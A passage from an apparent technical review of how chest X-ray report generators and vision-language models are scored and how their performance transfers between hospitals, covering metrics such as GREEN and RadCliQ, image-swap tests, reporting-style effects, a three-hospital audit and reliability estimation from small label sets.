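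More data did not clearly solve the problem for this generation of models. Babar and colleagues lacked the computing power to train on MIMIC-CXR, the Boston collection, so they compared their baselines with published results. On MIMIC-CXR, the single best report had an accuracy of 0.871, compared with 0.868 for the best published generator.

Radiologists can notice missing content even when a report reads well. In *Automatic Medical Report Generation Based on Cross-View Attention* (2023), six radiologists rated a report generator trained on OpenI. They gave it high marks for fluency and its lowest mark for comprehensiveness. The paper attributes the low mark to OpenI's limited vocabulary.

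### Newer models and clinical scores

Generators now use far larger language models, and researchers have designed scores that measure clinical content. The review *Faithful AI in Medicine* describes a comparison in which BLEU and a score based on extracted labels agreed poorly with radiologists' ratings. RadGraph F1, which compares the clinical terms and relations in two reports, agreed better, and RadCliQ, which combines RadGraph F1 with BLEU, agreed better still. GREEN, a newer score, uses a language model to count matching findings and clinically significant errors, then divides the number of matches by the sum of the two.

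Seibold, Jaus and colleagues (2026), in *Radiological Report Generation as Grounded Set Prediction*, tested current generators against image-blind reports on both OpenI and MIMIC-CXR. The macro-F1 in the table measures how well the findings in the generated reports match the radiologists', averaged over findings so that rare ones count as much as common ones:

| | GREEN, OpenI | GREEN, MIMIC-CXR | Macro-F1, OpenI | Macro-F1, MIMIC-CXR |
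|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed normal report | 0.615 | 0.160 | 0.040 | 0.008 |
| Most common report | 0.649 | 0.188 | 0.040 | 0.008 |
| MedGemma | 0.649 | 0.280 | 0.190 | 0.232 |
| CheXOne | 0.608 | 0.317 | 0.268 | 0.339 |
| MAIRA-2 | 0.597 | 0.308 | 0.280 | 0.337 |
| LLaVA-Rad | 0.487 | 0.297 | 0.308 | 0.366 |

All four models detect findings that a fixed report cannot, and on MIMIC-CXR they beat the fixed reports on GREEN. But on OpenI, none of them scores higher on GREEN than the most common report. GREEN gives credit for each matching normal statement, and OpenI's reports contain many such statements. The fixed report's macro-F1 of 0.040 probably comes entirely from the label "no finding". If the score covers the usual 14 labels, an F1 of 0.56 on that label and zero on the other 13 would average 0.040.

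Seibold and colleagues' own system, CheXTR, shows how misleading GREEN can be on OpenI. It predicts a list of findings from the image and then fills in a fixed template, with no language model. On OpenI, it had the highest micro-F1, which pools all the findings, of any system they tested (0.556, against 0.420 for the fixed normal report), but its GREEN score was only 0.510, against 0.615 for the fixed normal report. On MIMIC-CXR, CheXTR had a macro-F1 of 0.409, while a language model that wrote reports directly from the same kind of image encoder reached 0.352. This suggests that learning the findings and the wording together reduces accuracy somewhat.

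Fixed phrases are also a problem in chest CT, where data are scarcer. *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?* (Maye-Lasserre, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined four published chest CT report generators using 25,678 studies, more than six times as many as in OpenI. The generators had BLEU scores of 0.24 to 0.28, but their macro-F1 was below 0.20. They caught 0% to 9% of cases for the rarest quarter of findings. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues call this "template collapse" and attribute it to limited data, the rarity of most findings and the difficulty of extracting signals from three-dimensional scans.

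The alternative system trains a separate detector for 18 findings and passes its output, along with similar past reports, to a language model whose weights stay fixed. It scored lower on BLEU (0.21) but had a macro-F1 of 0.49 and caught 63% of the rarest findings, so the collection evidently held enough information for a model to learn them. The experiment doesn't isolate the cause of the difference, since the new system also used a different image encoder.

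### Swapping the radiograph

Shuffling reports shows whether the image matters on average. A more precise version of the test changes the image and keeps the question the same. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) applied it to eight systems, using 2,548 yes-or-no questions about radiographs from MIMIC-CXR. The study tested question answering, not report writing, and none of the models had been fine-tuned on a small dataset.

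For each question that asks whether a finding is present, the test works as follows:

1. Ask the question with the original radiograph, and keep the case only if the answer is correct.
2. Replace the radiograph with one from another patient who has the same label for that finding, and ask again. The answer should stay the same.
3. Replace it with one from a patient with the opposite label, and ask again. The answer should change.
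4. Subtract the share of answers that changed in step 2 from the share that changed in step 3.

MedGemma 1.5, for example, changed 23.9% of its correct answers after a same-label swap and 53.5% after an opposite-label swap, a difference of 29.6 points. The subtraction matters because a model that changes its answers at random would look responsive if judged on opposite-label swaps alone. A model is right about the new radiograph if it keeps its correct answer after a same-label swap or changes it after an opposite-label swap, so the difference equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, measured on the replacement images. It is 0 for any system that always gives the same answer.

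| System | Input | Accuracy (%) | Balanced accuracy where the image is needed (%) | Changed, same label (%) | Changed, opposite label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | Image and question | 68.8 | 63.4 | 22.3 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Image and question | 65.0 | 61.0 | 25.7 | 48.4 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | Image and question | 58.2 | 57.4 | 23.9 | 53.5 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | Image and question | 47.9 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 |
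| Mistral-Small-4-119B | Image and question | 46.6 | 48.9 | 13.6 | 15.0 |
| MedGemma-27B-text | Question only | 55.3 | 53.0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Question only | 40.7 | 43.3 | 0 | 0 |
| RAD-DINO classifier | Image only | 72.2 | 66.0 | 17.7 | 59.5 |

The RAD-DINO classifier could answer only the questions about findings, so its two accuracy figures cover fewer questions than the others'.

MedGemma-27B-text received no radiographs but scored higher than two models that did. LLaVA-Med answered yes to every question. Mistral changed its answers about as often when the label stayed the same as when the label changed, so its answers did not follow the finding.

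Four systems use the image, but they kept between 40% and 52% of their correct answers after the opposite-label swap. Those answers don't necessarily come from the question, since the RAD-DINO classifier, which receives no question, kept 40.5%. A system that uses only the image but often misreads it will also give the same answer for two patients with opposite labels. The test measures how closely answers follow the finding, but it can't distinguish misreading the image from guessing.

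Accuracy hides a constant answer because it depends on how many questions have "yes" as the correct answer. If that share is π, then

$$\text{accuracy}=\pi\times\text{sensitivity}+(1-\pi)\times\text{specificity}$$

A model that always answers yes has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%, so its accuracy is π. The finding was present in 1,102 of the 1,852 questions about findings, or 59.5%, and LLaVA-Med's accuracy on these questions was 59.7% (it failed to answer a few). Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so any model that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

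If the questions cover several findings, a model can still score above 50% without an image by answering yes for the common findings and no for the rare ones. Lotfinia and colleagues prevented this in their largest group of questions by choosing 50 patients with each finding and 50 without it.

In a repeat of the test on 1,380 questions from Stanford's CheXpert collection, each system behaved as before. MedGemma-27B-text's accuracy on questions about findings was 57.5% on the Boston data and 47.1% at Stanford. The model answered without seeing any radiographs from either hospital, and its balanced accuracy was 49% in Boston and 50% at Stanford. Its accuracy fell because "yes" was the correct answer to a smaller share of the Stanford questions, so the drop does not show that the model failed to generalise.

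Comparisons with doctors can go wrong for the same reason. On 200 cases, half of them with the finding, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and the systems scored between 50% and 73%. The radiologists were given images of 512 by 512 pixels, and the systems were given images of 224 by 224. On another 80 cases, all with the finding, LLaVA-Med scored 100% and three radiologists scored between 59% and 81%.

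### The same findings in other words

A model that does read the image can still lose points at a new hospital because the radiologists there write differently. Jeong and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 to rewrite radiologists' reports in 12 ways, including the terser style that moved CheXOne up to first place. Other rewrites replaced prose with headings, or "cardiomegaly" with "enlarged cardiac silhouette". They then used o3 again to reject versions that altered the clinical meaning.

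Thirteen radiologists checked 480 pairs of original and rewritten reports, drawn from four collections that included OpenI. They rated the rewritten report at least as realistic as the original in 92.7% of the pairs. They judged the two reports clinically equivalent in 429 pairs and saw a minor difference in 45. The other 6 pairs differed in a way that could lead a doctor to treat the patient differently.

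For one OpenI patient, shortening the reference report lowered CheXagent's GREEN score from 0.833 to 0, even though CheXagent's report stayed the same. That report missed a granuloma (a small, usually harmless nodule) but correctly described the normal structures around it. The score of 0.833 is what five matches and one error would give. The shorter reference summed up the normal findings in one phrase, and GREEN no longer counted any match.

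Rewriting the reference reports did not affect all models equally. With the original references, Libra scored significantly better than CheXOne on MIMIC-CXR under RadCliQ. With 12 kinds of rewritten references, Libra was significantly better in only two cases, significantly worse in six, and tied in four. On another large collection, ReXGradient-160K, merging separate remarks about the heart and the mediastinum (the space between the lungs) into one about the "cardiomediastinal" outline improved MedVersa's score and worsened MedGemma's. MedVersa used that word in 59.6% of its reports, and MedGemma in 0.7%.

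The rewritten references only approximate another hospital's reports. A terse reference contains less to check a model against, so part of the score change reflects lost information. Real hospitals differ in several reporting habits at once, and when Jeong and colleagues combined two or three changes, the rankings generally shifted more.

### How much of a drop can be style

None of these experiments tested a report generator at a second hospital and then rewrote that hospital's reports in the first hospital's style, which would measure how much of a drop in performance comes from style. They do show that the amount style could contribute depends heavily on which score is used.

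Reporting style can account for nearly all of a model's BLEU gain from fine-tuning. Li, Renner and colleagues (2026), in *Corpus Characterization and Inverse Constitutional Fine-Tuning for Style-Aware Radiology Reports*, fine-tuned MedGemma 4B on 25,245 Stanford images with reports. Its BLEU-4 on another 2,000 Stanford images rose from 0.006 to 0.308. Li and colleagues attribute the gain to layout and wording, and they did not test whether the model got better at finding disease. A fine-tuned model that moved to a hospital with a different layout could lose most of that gain without making more clinical errors.

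Style can also explain a typical drop in RadCliQ or RadGraph F1. Jeong and colleagues found that some rewrites moved a model's average on these scores by 1.5 to 2 times the standard deviation across all 36 combinations of model and dataset. RadGraph F1 was on average the most sensitive of the five main clinical scores, although it matches radiologists' judgments better than BLEU does. GREEN was steadier, and CRIMSON, which ignores normal findings, was steadier still. Rankings by an F1 over five extracted labels rarely changed in a statistically meaningful way, so style is unlikely to explain a large drop in that score, though a difference in how common the findings are could.

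BERTScore compares the meanings of words, so a change of vocabulary should affect it less than it affects BLEU. But a 2026 review, *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation*, warns that BERTScore can also give high scores to plausible but wrong statements.

The mix of patients can give a model a higher score at a hospital where it actually performs worse. In Seibold and colleagues' results, CheXOne's GREEN score is 0.317 in Boston and 0.608 in Indiana, but it beats the fixed normal report by 0.157 in Boston and trails it by 0.007 in Indiana. A researcher comparing a generator across hospitals therefore needs the fixed report's score at each of them, and preferably also the generator's score after shuffling its reports.

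For some purposes, the comparison should still include style. Jeong and colleagues advise a hospital considering a model to score it against reference reports in the hospital's own style, since following local conventions may be part of what makes a report good there.

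## What have tests across hospitals shown for vision-language models?

Researchers have rarely trained a VLM on OpenI and then tested it on another hospital's patients without further training. In most tests, models are trained on Boston's MIMIC-CXR collection and tested on OpenI. The most detailed test compares large pretrained models at three hospitals.

### Trained in Indiana, tested elsewhere

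The best direct evidence comes from the *ReXrank* leaderboard, which includes three report generators trained or fine-tuned on OpenI. VLCI and Cvt2distilgpt2 each have two versions, one trained on OpenI and one on MIMIC-CXR. The third, BiomedGPT, is a general biomedical model fine-tuned on OpenI.

The leaderboard's organisers ran every model on four test sets: 590 studies from OpenI, 2,347 from MIMIC-CXR, 200 from Stanford's CheXpert Plus, and 10,000 from ReXGradient, a private set covering 67 medical sites in the United States. Their main measure is RadCliQ, which estimates how many errors a radiologist would find in a report. They publish its reciprocal, so higher is better:

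| Model | Training reports | OpenI | ReXGradient | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLCI | OpenI | 1.38 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| VLCI | MIMIC-CXR | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Cvt2distilgpt2 | OpenI | 1.28 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Cvt2distilgpt2 | MIMIC-CXR | 1.13 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| BiomedGPT | OpenI | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4V | General model | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.57 |

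Comparing a model's scores across hospitals, along a row, exaggerates the loss. The OpenI version of VLCI falls from 1.38 in Indiana to 0.60 in Boston, but the Boston version also scores higher in Indiana than in Boston, because OpenI is the easiest of the four sets for nearly every model. Comparing models at the same hospital, down a column, is fairer because the patients and the radiologists' reports stay the same. In Boston, the OpenI versions score 0.08 and 0.11 lower than the Boston-trained versions of the same models, gaps several times the margin of error. They do about as well there as GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that nobody had adapted to chest X-rays. At Stanford, they trail the Boston-trained versions by 0.03 and 0.05, gaps too small to confirm with 200 studies.

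Writing style doesn't explain all of the Boston gap. Another leaderboard score uses software to extract 14 labels from both the generated report and the radiologist's and then compares them, so it depends mainly on which findings the report mentions. On MIMIC-CXR, the OpenI versions got 0.21 and 0.19 on this score, while their twins got 0.30 and 0.33.

On ReXGradient, by contrast, the OpenI version of VLCI came third of 16 models, well ahead of the version trained on Boston data, and the two versions of Cvt2distilgpt2 scored almost the same. A few thousand Indiana reports may teach a model something that works across 67 sites. Another possible explanation is that ReXGradient, like OpenI, contains many normal studies, so models that habitually write normal sentences score well on both. GPT-4V's GREEN score, which gives credit for matching normal statements, was 0.50 on ReXGradient and 0.16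 on the Boston data, which supports the second explanation. Scoring a fixed normal report would help show which explanation is right, but the leaderboard doesn't include one. VLCI also contains a pretrained transformer, so it may have learned from more than OpenI.

A fourth model provides much weaker evidence than a direct test of transfer from OpenI would. In *Enhancing Biomedical Multi-modal Representation Learning...*, Zhong, Batmanghelich and Sun (2025) trained a contrastive model on 6,469 image-report pairs from OpenI and evaluated it on Stanford's CheXpert images. Before the test, they trained it further on 20,596 CheXpert images, about three times the number from OpenI. Its text encoder had also already been trained on MIMIC-CXR reports.

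One study tested a model pretrained on OpenI on 500 images from Stanford for two findings. It reported only accuracy, which was 93.4% for consolidation and 51.8% for pleural effusion. Always giving the more common answer would be right at least half the time, so the effusion result is at most 1.8 points better than that. The consolidation result could come from answering "no" for almost every image if few of the 500 showed consolidation. Half of the eight accuracies listed for the four models compared are below 50%. Another model's accuracies, 71.11% and 28.89%, are impossible with 500 images because neither works out to a whole number of images. All four models had the same OpenI pretraining, so we can't tell from this comparison whether that pretraining helped at Stanford.

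### Trained in Boston, tested in Indiana

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *AR-RRG*, trained a report generator on 62,485 abnormal studies from MIMIC-CXR, a Boston dataset, and tested it on OpenI without adapting it. The system detects abnormalities, looks up similar past reports and passes both to a language model. Its BLEU-4 score was 0.201, while the best of 15 generators fine-tuned on OpenI scored 0.193. PromptMRG, another generator trained on Boston data, scored only 0.098.

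The lead of 0.008 is too small to mean much, since studies often test on different selections of OpenI patients. The system's BLEU-4 was also higher on OpenI than on data from its home hospital, where it was 0.152, so OpenI's repetitive wording evidently helped. Zhang and colleagues measured clinical content on MIMIC-CXR but published only word-overlap scores for OpenI. Their result shows that a model can match OpenI's phrasing without fine-tuning on it, but not how many findings the model got right.

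Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Entity-Informed Token Weights for Local Vision–Language Pretraining in Chest X-rays*, trained a small model, CheXLoc, on 240,197 MIMIC-CXR radiographs. They used clinical scores to compare it with nine other models on all 2,955 OpenI studies, without fine-tuning any of them on OpenI. MedGemma came first with a 1/RadCliQ of 1.132. CheXLoc came second with 1.073, although it has only about 7% as many parameters as MedGemma.

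CheXLoc's score fell from 1.226 in Boston to 1.073 in Indiana, while the score of MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model, rose from 0.694 to 0.881. CheXLoc's lead therefore shrank from 0.53 to 0.19. Most scores rise on OpenI, the Indiana test set, so CheXLoc's drop is a sign of a real transfer loss. A researcher who looked only at its OpenI score would miss that loss.

These scores also depend only weakly on the radiograph. When Liu and colleagues replaced the Boston test images with blank ones, CheXLoc's 1/RadCliQ fell by 0.434, but the other models' scores fell by only 0.019 to 0.235.

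The way researchers run a model can matter more than the hospital. MedVersa scored 0.505 on OpenI in Liu and colleagues' test, the worst of ten models, but 1.46 on the leaderboard, the best of 16. The leaderboard's 590 studies come from the same set of 2,955, so different patients can't explain a gap that large. MedVersa's word-overlap score in Liu and colleagues' test was 0.000, so it may have returned something other than a report. MAIRA-2 scored 0.881 in one test and 1.30 in the other. It accepts text about the examination along with the image, and the leaderboard's organisers supplied a sentence describing the views, so a difference in the text could explain part of the gap. A hospital could also run one of these models incorrectly and blame the model, or its own patients, for the poor results.

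### The best model at home

Several studies have found that models rank differently on MIMIC-CXR, from Boston, than on OpenI, from Indiana. In *Longitudinal Data and a Semantic Similarity Reward for Chest X-Ray Report Generation* (2023), one version of an older report generator beat another on every measure on MIMIC-CXR but did worse on OpenI. The paper's own model, CXRMate, was built to use a patient's previous report, which OpenI lacks because it has only one study per patient. CXRMate still agreed best with the Indiana radiologists on the findings extracted from the reports.

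Moon and colleagues found a larger reversal between two variants of MedViLL that differed only in which parts of the input could influence one another during pretraining. On MIMIC-CXR, from Boston, the variants had AUROCs of 0.980 and 0.984. After fine-tuning on OpenI, from Indiana, the first scored 0.892 and the second 0.758. Both variants read the radiologist's report along with the image, so the result concerns text as much as radiographs.

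Further training can widen such differences. *Random Direct Preference Optimization for Radiography Report Generation* (2025) describes an extra training step that teaches a report generator to prefer one report over another. Large gains on MIMIC-CXR or CheXpert often came with losses on OpenI, which the paper attributes to differences in reporting style. A developer who picks a model by its score at the training hospital may therefore pick the wrong one for another hospital, even when the candidates are closely related.

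### Data from many sites

OpenI has no hospital labels, so researchers can't use it to train on some hospitals and test on another. *ReXGradient-160K* (Zhang, Acosta and colleagues, 2025) makes this possible with 160,000 chest X-ray studies of 109,487 patients from 79 sites in three US health systems. The dataset lists each study's institution and equipment manufacturer. *ReXVQA* (2025), a set of questions built on the same data, reports four health systems rather than three and says that each manufacturer's machines are spread across all of them, which makes it easier to separate scanner effects from hospital effects.

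The standard split doesn't by itself test a model at hospitals it wasn't trained on. The patient counts of the training, validation and test parts add up exactly to the total, so no patient appears in two parts, but a hospital can. A model fitted to the training part and scored on the test part has therefore had an internal test, however many hospitals the data cover.

CheXLoc's best result came on ReXGradient, which Liu and colleagues describe as an external dataset. CheXLoc's 1/RadCliQ there was 1.520, about 56% above MAIRA-2's. But they used the standard split, which includes 140,000 training studies, and apparently trained CheXLoc's report writer on them. On OpenI, the one dataset they used only for testing, CheXLoc's lead over MAIRA-2 was 22%, and MedGemma scored higher than CheXLoc.

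The leaderboard also allows a small test of training at more than one hospital, because it includes three generators of the same design, one trained on Stanford reports, one on Boston reports and one on both. They scored 0.79, 0.78 and 0.83 on ReXGradient, and 0.92, 0.99 and 1.18 on OpenI. The model trained at both hospitals scored best on both external sets, but it also had more data, so its lead could come from either the variety or the amount of data.

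Reporting style remains a problem in the multi-site data. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) notes that many ReXGradient reports are structured, with more sections and finer divisions than a plain paragraph of findings. Harrison.Rad 1.5 had a RadGraph F1 of 0.124 on this set, about half that of CheXOne's best version, but this score reflects the format of its reports as much as its reading of the images. Zhang, Acosta and colleagues also used GPT-4o to sort every original report into four sections, so the reference text differs slightly from what the radiologists wrote.

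### Matching images to text

Contrastive models and related ones return a score for each finding, so writing style isn't an issue in their output. Kuhn, Serra and Buettner (2026), in *Non-Contrastive Vision-Language Learning with Predictive Embedding Alignment*, trained one of these related models, NOVA, on 130,291 image-report pairs from MIMIC-CXR. NOVA learns to predict a report's embedding from its radiograph instead of pushing mismatched pairs apart. A second part of the training objective keeps the embeddings from all becoming the same.

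Kuhn and colleagues tested the model zero-shot on five findings. Its average AUROC was 0.758 on internal images from Boston, 0.732 on NIH images and 0.798 on Stanford images. This model therefore shows no general loss at new hospitals, but differences in labels and patients could easily hide a loss of a few hundredths, and they counted every uncertain Stanford label as negative.

The training method made a larger difference than the hospital. A general image-and-text model fine-tuned on the same Boston pairs averaged 0.697 at Stanford, with a standard deviation of 0.032 over three runs. NOVA's standard deviation was 0.003. Stability across runs matters because a single run of an unstable method can make transfer look much better or worse than it usually is.

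Bouaziz and colleagues set a harder task. They trained a model to match radiographs and text from PadChest, the Spanish collection, then tested whether it could pick the exact match for each OpenI image out of 6,800 entries. In about 6,800 attempts, the better of two versions ranked the right entry first about four times and in the top ten about 14 times. Guessing would be expected to do so once and ten times, respectively.

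That result can't show how much performance the model loses at a new hospital, because it did almost as badly on data from its own. On 15,000 PadChest entries, it ranked the correct match in its top ten only 36 times (0.24%). The test is also stricter than any clinical use, because it counts only one match as correct even when many entries fit equally well. Several OpenI images can share a report, and much of the Spanish text consists of standard phrases made from labels. Bouaziz and colleagues acknowledge this and don't treat the result as a measure of clinical matching.

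The same study used adversarial adaptation to try to make an image classifier transfer better from NIH to Stanford. This method trains a second network to predict from the embedding which hospital an image came from, and trains the image encoder to make that prediction fail. The aim is for the encoder to keep what the hospitals have in common. The method needs images from the new hospital but no labels.

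The AUROC at Stanford rose early in training, then fell as the weight on defeating the second network increased. One likely reason is that hospitals differ in how many of their patients are sick as well as in their machines, so an encoder that hides every difference between two hospitals must also hide some signs of disease. A method that only matches the averages and correlations of the embeddings was less erratic. A hospital without labels couldn't tell when to stop training, because the decline shows up only in the AUROC, which requires labels to compute.

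Bouaziz and colleagues compared an encoder pretrained on unlabelled chest X-rays with one pretrained on everyday photographs. The chest X-ray encoder raised the Stanford AUROC from 0.82 to 0.87 when they trained only a final layer, and from 0.85 to 0.88 when they trained a little more of the network. They kept no records of repeated runs for these results and do not claim that the differences are larger than chance. Because scores can vary so much between runs, the gain of 0.03 in particular may be due to chance.

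### Six findings at three hospitals

The most thorough test of VLMs across hospitals is the August 2026 audit by Yu and colleagues. They asked MedGemma 4B, CheXagent 8B and LLaVA-Med 7B about atelectasis, cardiomegaly, consolidation, edema, pleural effusion and pneumothorax on radiographs from three collections. They asked about the six findings both together and one at a time, collecting more than 345,000 judgements.

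The collections differ in more than their location:

| | MIMIC-CXR | OpenI | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Boston, intensive care | Indiana, outpatients | Spain, adults at a regional hospital |
| Studies scored | 3,066 | 3,851 | 4,998 |
| Prevalence, lowest to highest finding | 19% to 97% | 0.4% to 9.7% | 0.1% to 9.3% |
| MedGemma judgements scored | 3,912 | 19,541 | 21,862 |
| CheXagent judgements scored | 6,966 | 23,093 | 29,988 |

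A prevalence of 97% for a finding is implausible even in intensive care. The figure is this high because the Boston labels come from a program that marks a finding as present or absent only if the report is clear about it. Yu and colleagues dropped all other cases, which removed almost four-fifths of MedGemma's Boston judgements. In the other two collections every judgement had a definite label, so findings that the report never mentioned evidently counted as absent.

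In the audit, CheXagent's false-positive rate for atelectasis, the share of patients without it whom the model calls positive, was 0.556 higher in Boston than in Indiana (95% interval 0.395 to 0.714). The difference was 0.262 for edema and 0.175 for effusion, and the Boston rate was higher for all six findings. But a Boston patient counts as free of atelectasis only if the radiologist explicitly ruled it out, which probably happens most often when the image gives some reason to suspect it. In Indiana, anyone whose report doesn't mention it counts as free of it. The Boston negatives are therefore likely to be harder cases, as well as much sicker people. There are also few of them, and MedGemma's false-positive rate for atelectasis in Boston is based on 18 patients. The increase is too large and consistent to be chance, but it is unclear how much of it comes from the model.

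False negatives varied even more. In Boston, CheXagent missed between 8% and 44% of cases, depending on the finding. On PadChest, it missed every case of five findings and 89% of cardiomegaly cases. When asked about all six findings together, MedGemma reported none in its 21,862 PadChest judgements. The number of positive cases ranged from 6 to 222 per finding, so small samples alone don't explain these misses.

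MedGemma agreed with the labels 97.0% of the time across OpenI and PadChest, but only 60.2% of the time in Boston. A hospital that relied on the first figure would badly overestimate the model. On PadChest, a model that answers "absent" to everything agrees with the labels at least 90% of the time for every finding. Agreement was lowest in Boston even though MedGemma had trained on reports from that hospital. Liu and colleagues, who built CheXLoc, list the hospital's dataset, MIMIC-CXR, among the training data of both MedGemma and CheXagent. Prevalence and labelling therefore explain the low agreement better than unfamiliar images do.

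Yu and colleagues tried to separate the models' behaviour from the effect of the labels. They compared error rates between every pair of hospitals for both models and all six findings, which gave 36 comparisons for each type of error. After correction for the number of tests, 23 differences in false-positive rates and 24 in false-negative rates were significant. If the labels alone caused these differences, they should have appeared in the same places for both models, which received the same images and labels. For false positives, 17 of the 18 combinations of hospital pair and finding showed a significant difference for at least one model, but only 6 did for both. The models themselves, or the way they were prompted, evidently matter too. The labels may still have contributed, because two models can react differently to the same flawed labels.

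CheXagent could still extract some usable information from the Spanish images in PadChest. When Yu and colleagues asked about one finding at a time and compared the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no", its AUROC was 0.692, which is better than chance. Its written answers missed nearly all the sick patients, but a lower threshold for answering "yes" would have caught some of them. MedGemma, which had named no findings on PadChest, also began to name them when asked about each one separately.

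Asking separate questions did not help every model. It lowered overall accuracy by 3.0 percentage points for MedGemma and 11.4 for CheXagent, and LLaVA-Med went from calling every finding absent to calling every one present. In the first format, LLaVA-Med's accuracy at each hospital equaled the share of patients without the finding, so any change between hospitals reflected only how common the finding was. Yu and colleagues used one prompt throughout and can't tell whether the errors came from the model, the prompt or the software that read the model's answers.

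### Estimating reliability from 25 to 200 labels

Because agreement at one hospital is such a poor guide to agreement at the next, the new hospital has to measure it. Yu and colleagues tested how well this works when the model returns only "present" or "absent". The hospital labels 25, 50, 100 or 200 of its own judgements. It then estimates, for each pair of finding and verdict, such as "effusion: present", the probability that the verdict agrees with its reference label.

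Even 200 labels are thin. Six findings and two verdicts make 12 groups, or about 17 labels each on average, and a group like "pneumothorax: present" may have none. The estimate therefore has to borrow from somewhere. One standard solution, the Beta-Binomial method, mixes a group's own count with what is typical of other groups:

$$\hat P_j=\frac{y_j+\alpha}{n_j+\alpha+\beta}$$

Here *n*ⱼ is the number of labelled judgements in group *j*, and *y*ⱼ is the number that agreed with the label. The values of α and β come mostly from the other hospitals' data and act like a few extra judgements. Suppose judgements elsewhere agree with the label 90% of the time on average, and the rate varies enough between groups that α = 1.8 and β = 0.2. If 6 of 10 local judgements agree, the estimate is 7.8/12, or 65%. If the hospital has only one label and the model got it wrong, the estimate is 1.8/3, or 60%,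 whereas the raw proportion would be zero. As local labels accumulate, they quickly outweigh the other hospitals' data.

Yu and colleagues compared ten methods, treating each hospital in turn as the new one and repeating every setting ten times. Some methods learn a pattern from the other hospitals and adjust it. Others rely mainly on local counts. Five of them show the range. Calibration error is the average gap between the estimated and observed agreement, and the Brier score is the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome (1 for agreement, 0 for disagreement), so lower is better for both:

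| Method | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| One overall rate for every verdict | 0.109 | 0.118 |
| Pattern learned from all hospitals together | 0.114 | 0.116 |
| The same, with extra weight on local labels | 0.059 | 0.087 |
| Statistical model using local labels only | 0.058 | 0.086 |
| Beta-Binomial | 0.054 | 0.085 |

The pattern from other hospitals was almost useless unless local labels outweighed it. For MedGemma in Boston with 200 labels, the calibration error was 0.366 with a single overall rate, 0.209 with the pattern from other hospitals and 0.078 with Beta-Binomial. For CheXagent in Boston, the single rate was already fairly accurate, with an error of 0.113, and using the pattern from other hospitals increased the error to 0.224.

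Most of Beta-Binomial's advantage over the shared pattern comes from Boston, where its Brier score was better by 0.084. Its score was better by 0.008 in Indiana and the same in Spain. With three hospitals, the 95% interval for the average advantage just includes zero.

They also tested whether a hospital could pick the best method automatically by first trying each one on the other hospitals' data, and found that it could not. The selected methods had an average Brier score of 0.108, which was worse than the 0.085 from always using Beta-Binomial and only slightly better than using a single overall rate. The two best fixed methods differed by 0.0003 and swapped places when the questions came one at a time. Changing the version of the statistics software moved some calibration errors by as much as 0.23, mostly in Boston when there were few labels.

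The uncertainty estimates were also too optimistic. Ranges that should have contained the observed count 95% of the time contained it 87% of the time, and 78% in Boston. The ranges were less reliable for "present" verdicts than for "absent" ones (82% against 89%), and on average they spanned 30 percentage points. A hospital with 200 labels would learn only roughly how far to trust a verdict. The uncertainty would be greater than the stated range implies, and the estimate would be least precise where the model performs worst.

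These results all measure agreement with labels of moderate quality. The only human check was a single reader's review of 150 studies, which Yu and colleagues had chosen to include many suspected errors. The reader found errors in 21% of the judgements that the analysis had marked as riskiest and 13% of those marked safest. This difference is in the expected direction but could be due to chance.

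A group-level estimate also gives every "effusion: present" verdict the same reliability, so a radiologist can't use it to decide which ones to check first. Radiologists can use the model's internal probabilities for this instead. When Yu and colleagues used the probabilities of "yes" and "no" to predict whether a verdict agreed with its label, the AUROC was 0.796 for MedGemma and 0.743 for CheXagent.

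## Does starting from a large pretrained model remove the problem?

Most groups that fine-tune on OpenI today start from a pretrained model such as MedGemma, which has already trained on hundreds of thousands of radiographs, including many showing findings that are rare in OpenI. A few dozen local cases can then be enough for a good score at the hospital that supplied them, but the evidence that the fine-tuned model still works at other hospitals is much more mixed. The argument for optimism is that the pretrained model can already tell an effusion from a clear lung, so a small local dataset only has to adjust it, and a small adjustment should do little harm.

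### A few dozen cases

*Vision-Language Modelling for Radiological Imaging and Reports in the Low Data Regime* (Windsor, Jamaludin and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of how far pretraining can replace paired data. The researchers first trained an image encoder to match altered copies of the same radiograph, and a text encoder to match two sections of the same report. Neither step needs an image paired with a report. They then trained contrastive models on between 1% and 100% of 144,781 image-report pairs from Boston. With only 1,448 pairs, less than half of what OpenI offers, the model's zero-shot balanced accuracy over 12 conditions was 65.7%, and with a hundred times as many it was 68.5%. A general image-and-text model fine-tuned on every pair reached 65.3%. None of these models was good, since chance is 50%. The text encoder had also already learned from Boston reports, and the test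 patients came from the same hospital.

Nechaev, Przhezdzetskaia and colleagues (2025), in *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?*, kept pretrained image encoders fixed and trained only a final layer. They used between 5 and 1,000 Boston patients with each condition, plus five patients without it for each one. They then fitted a curve to the results from up to 50 cases:

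$$\text{AUROC}(n)=a-\frac{b}{n^{c}}$$

Here *n* is the number of positive cases, *a* is the limit that the AUROC approaches, and *b* and *c* set how quickly it gets there. The curve forecasts how many positive cases a hospital must label to reach an AUROC of 0.90. For the best encoder, XraySigLIP, the forecast was 100 or fewer for 13 of 20 conditions, and only 15 for edema. For an encoder pretrained on everyday photographs, the forecast for 16 of 21 conditions was either over a million cases or that no number would be enough. By the XraySigLIP forecasts, OpenI's 39 images with pneumonia and 45 with edema look almost sufficient.

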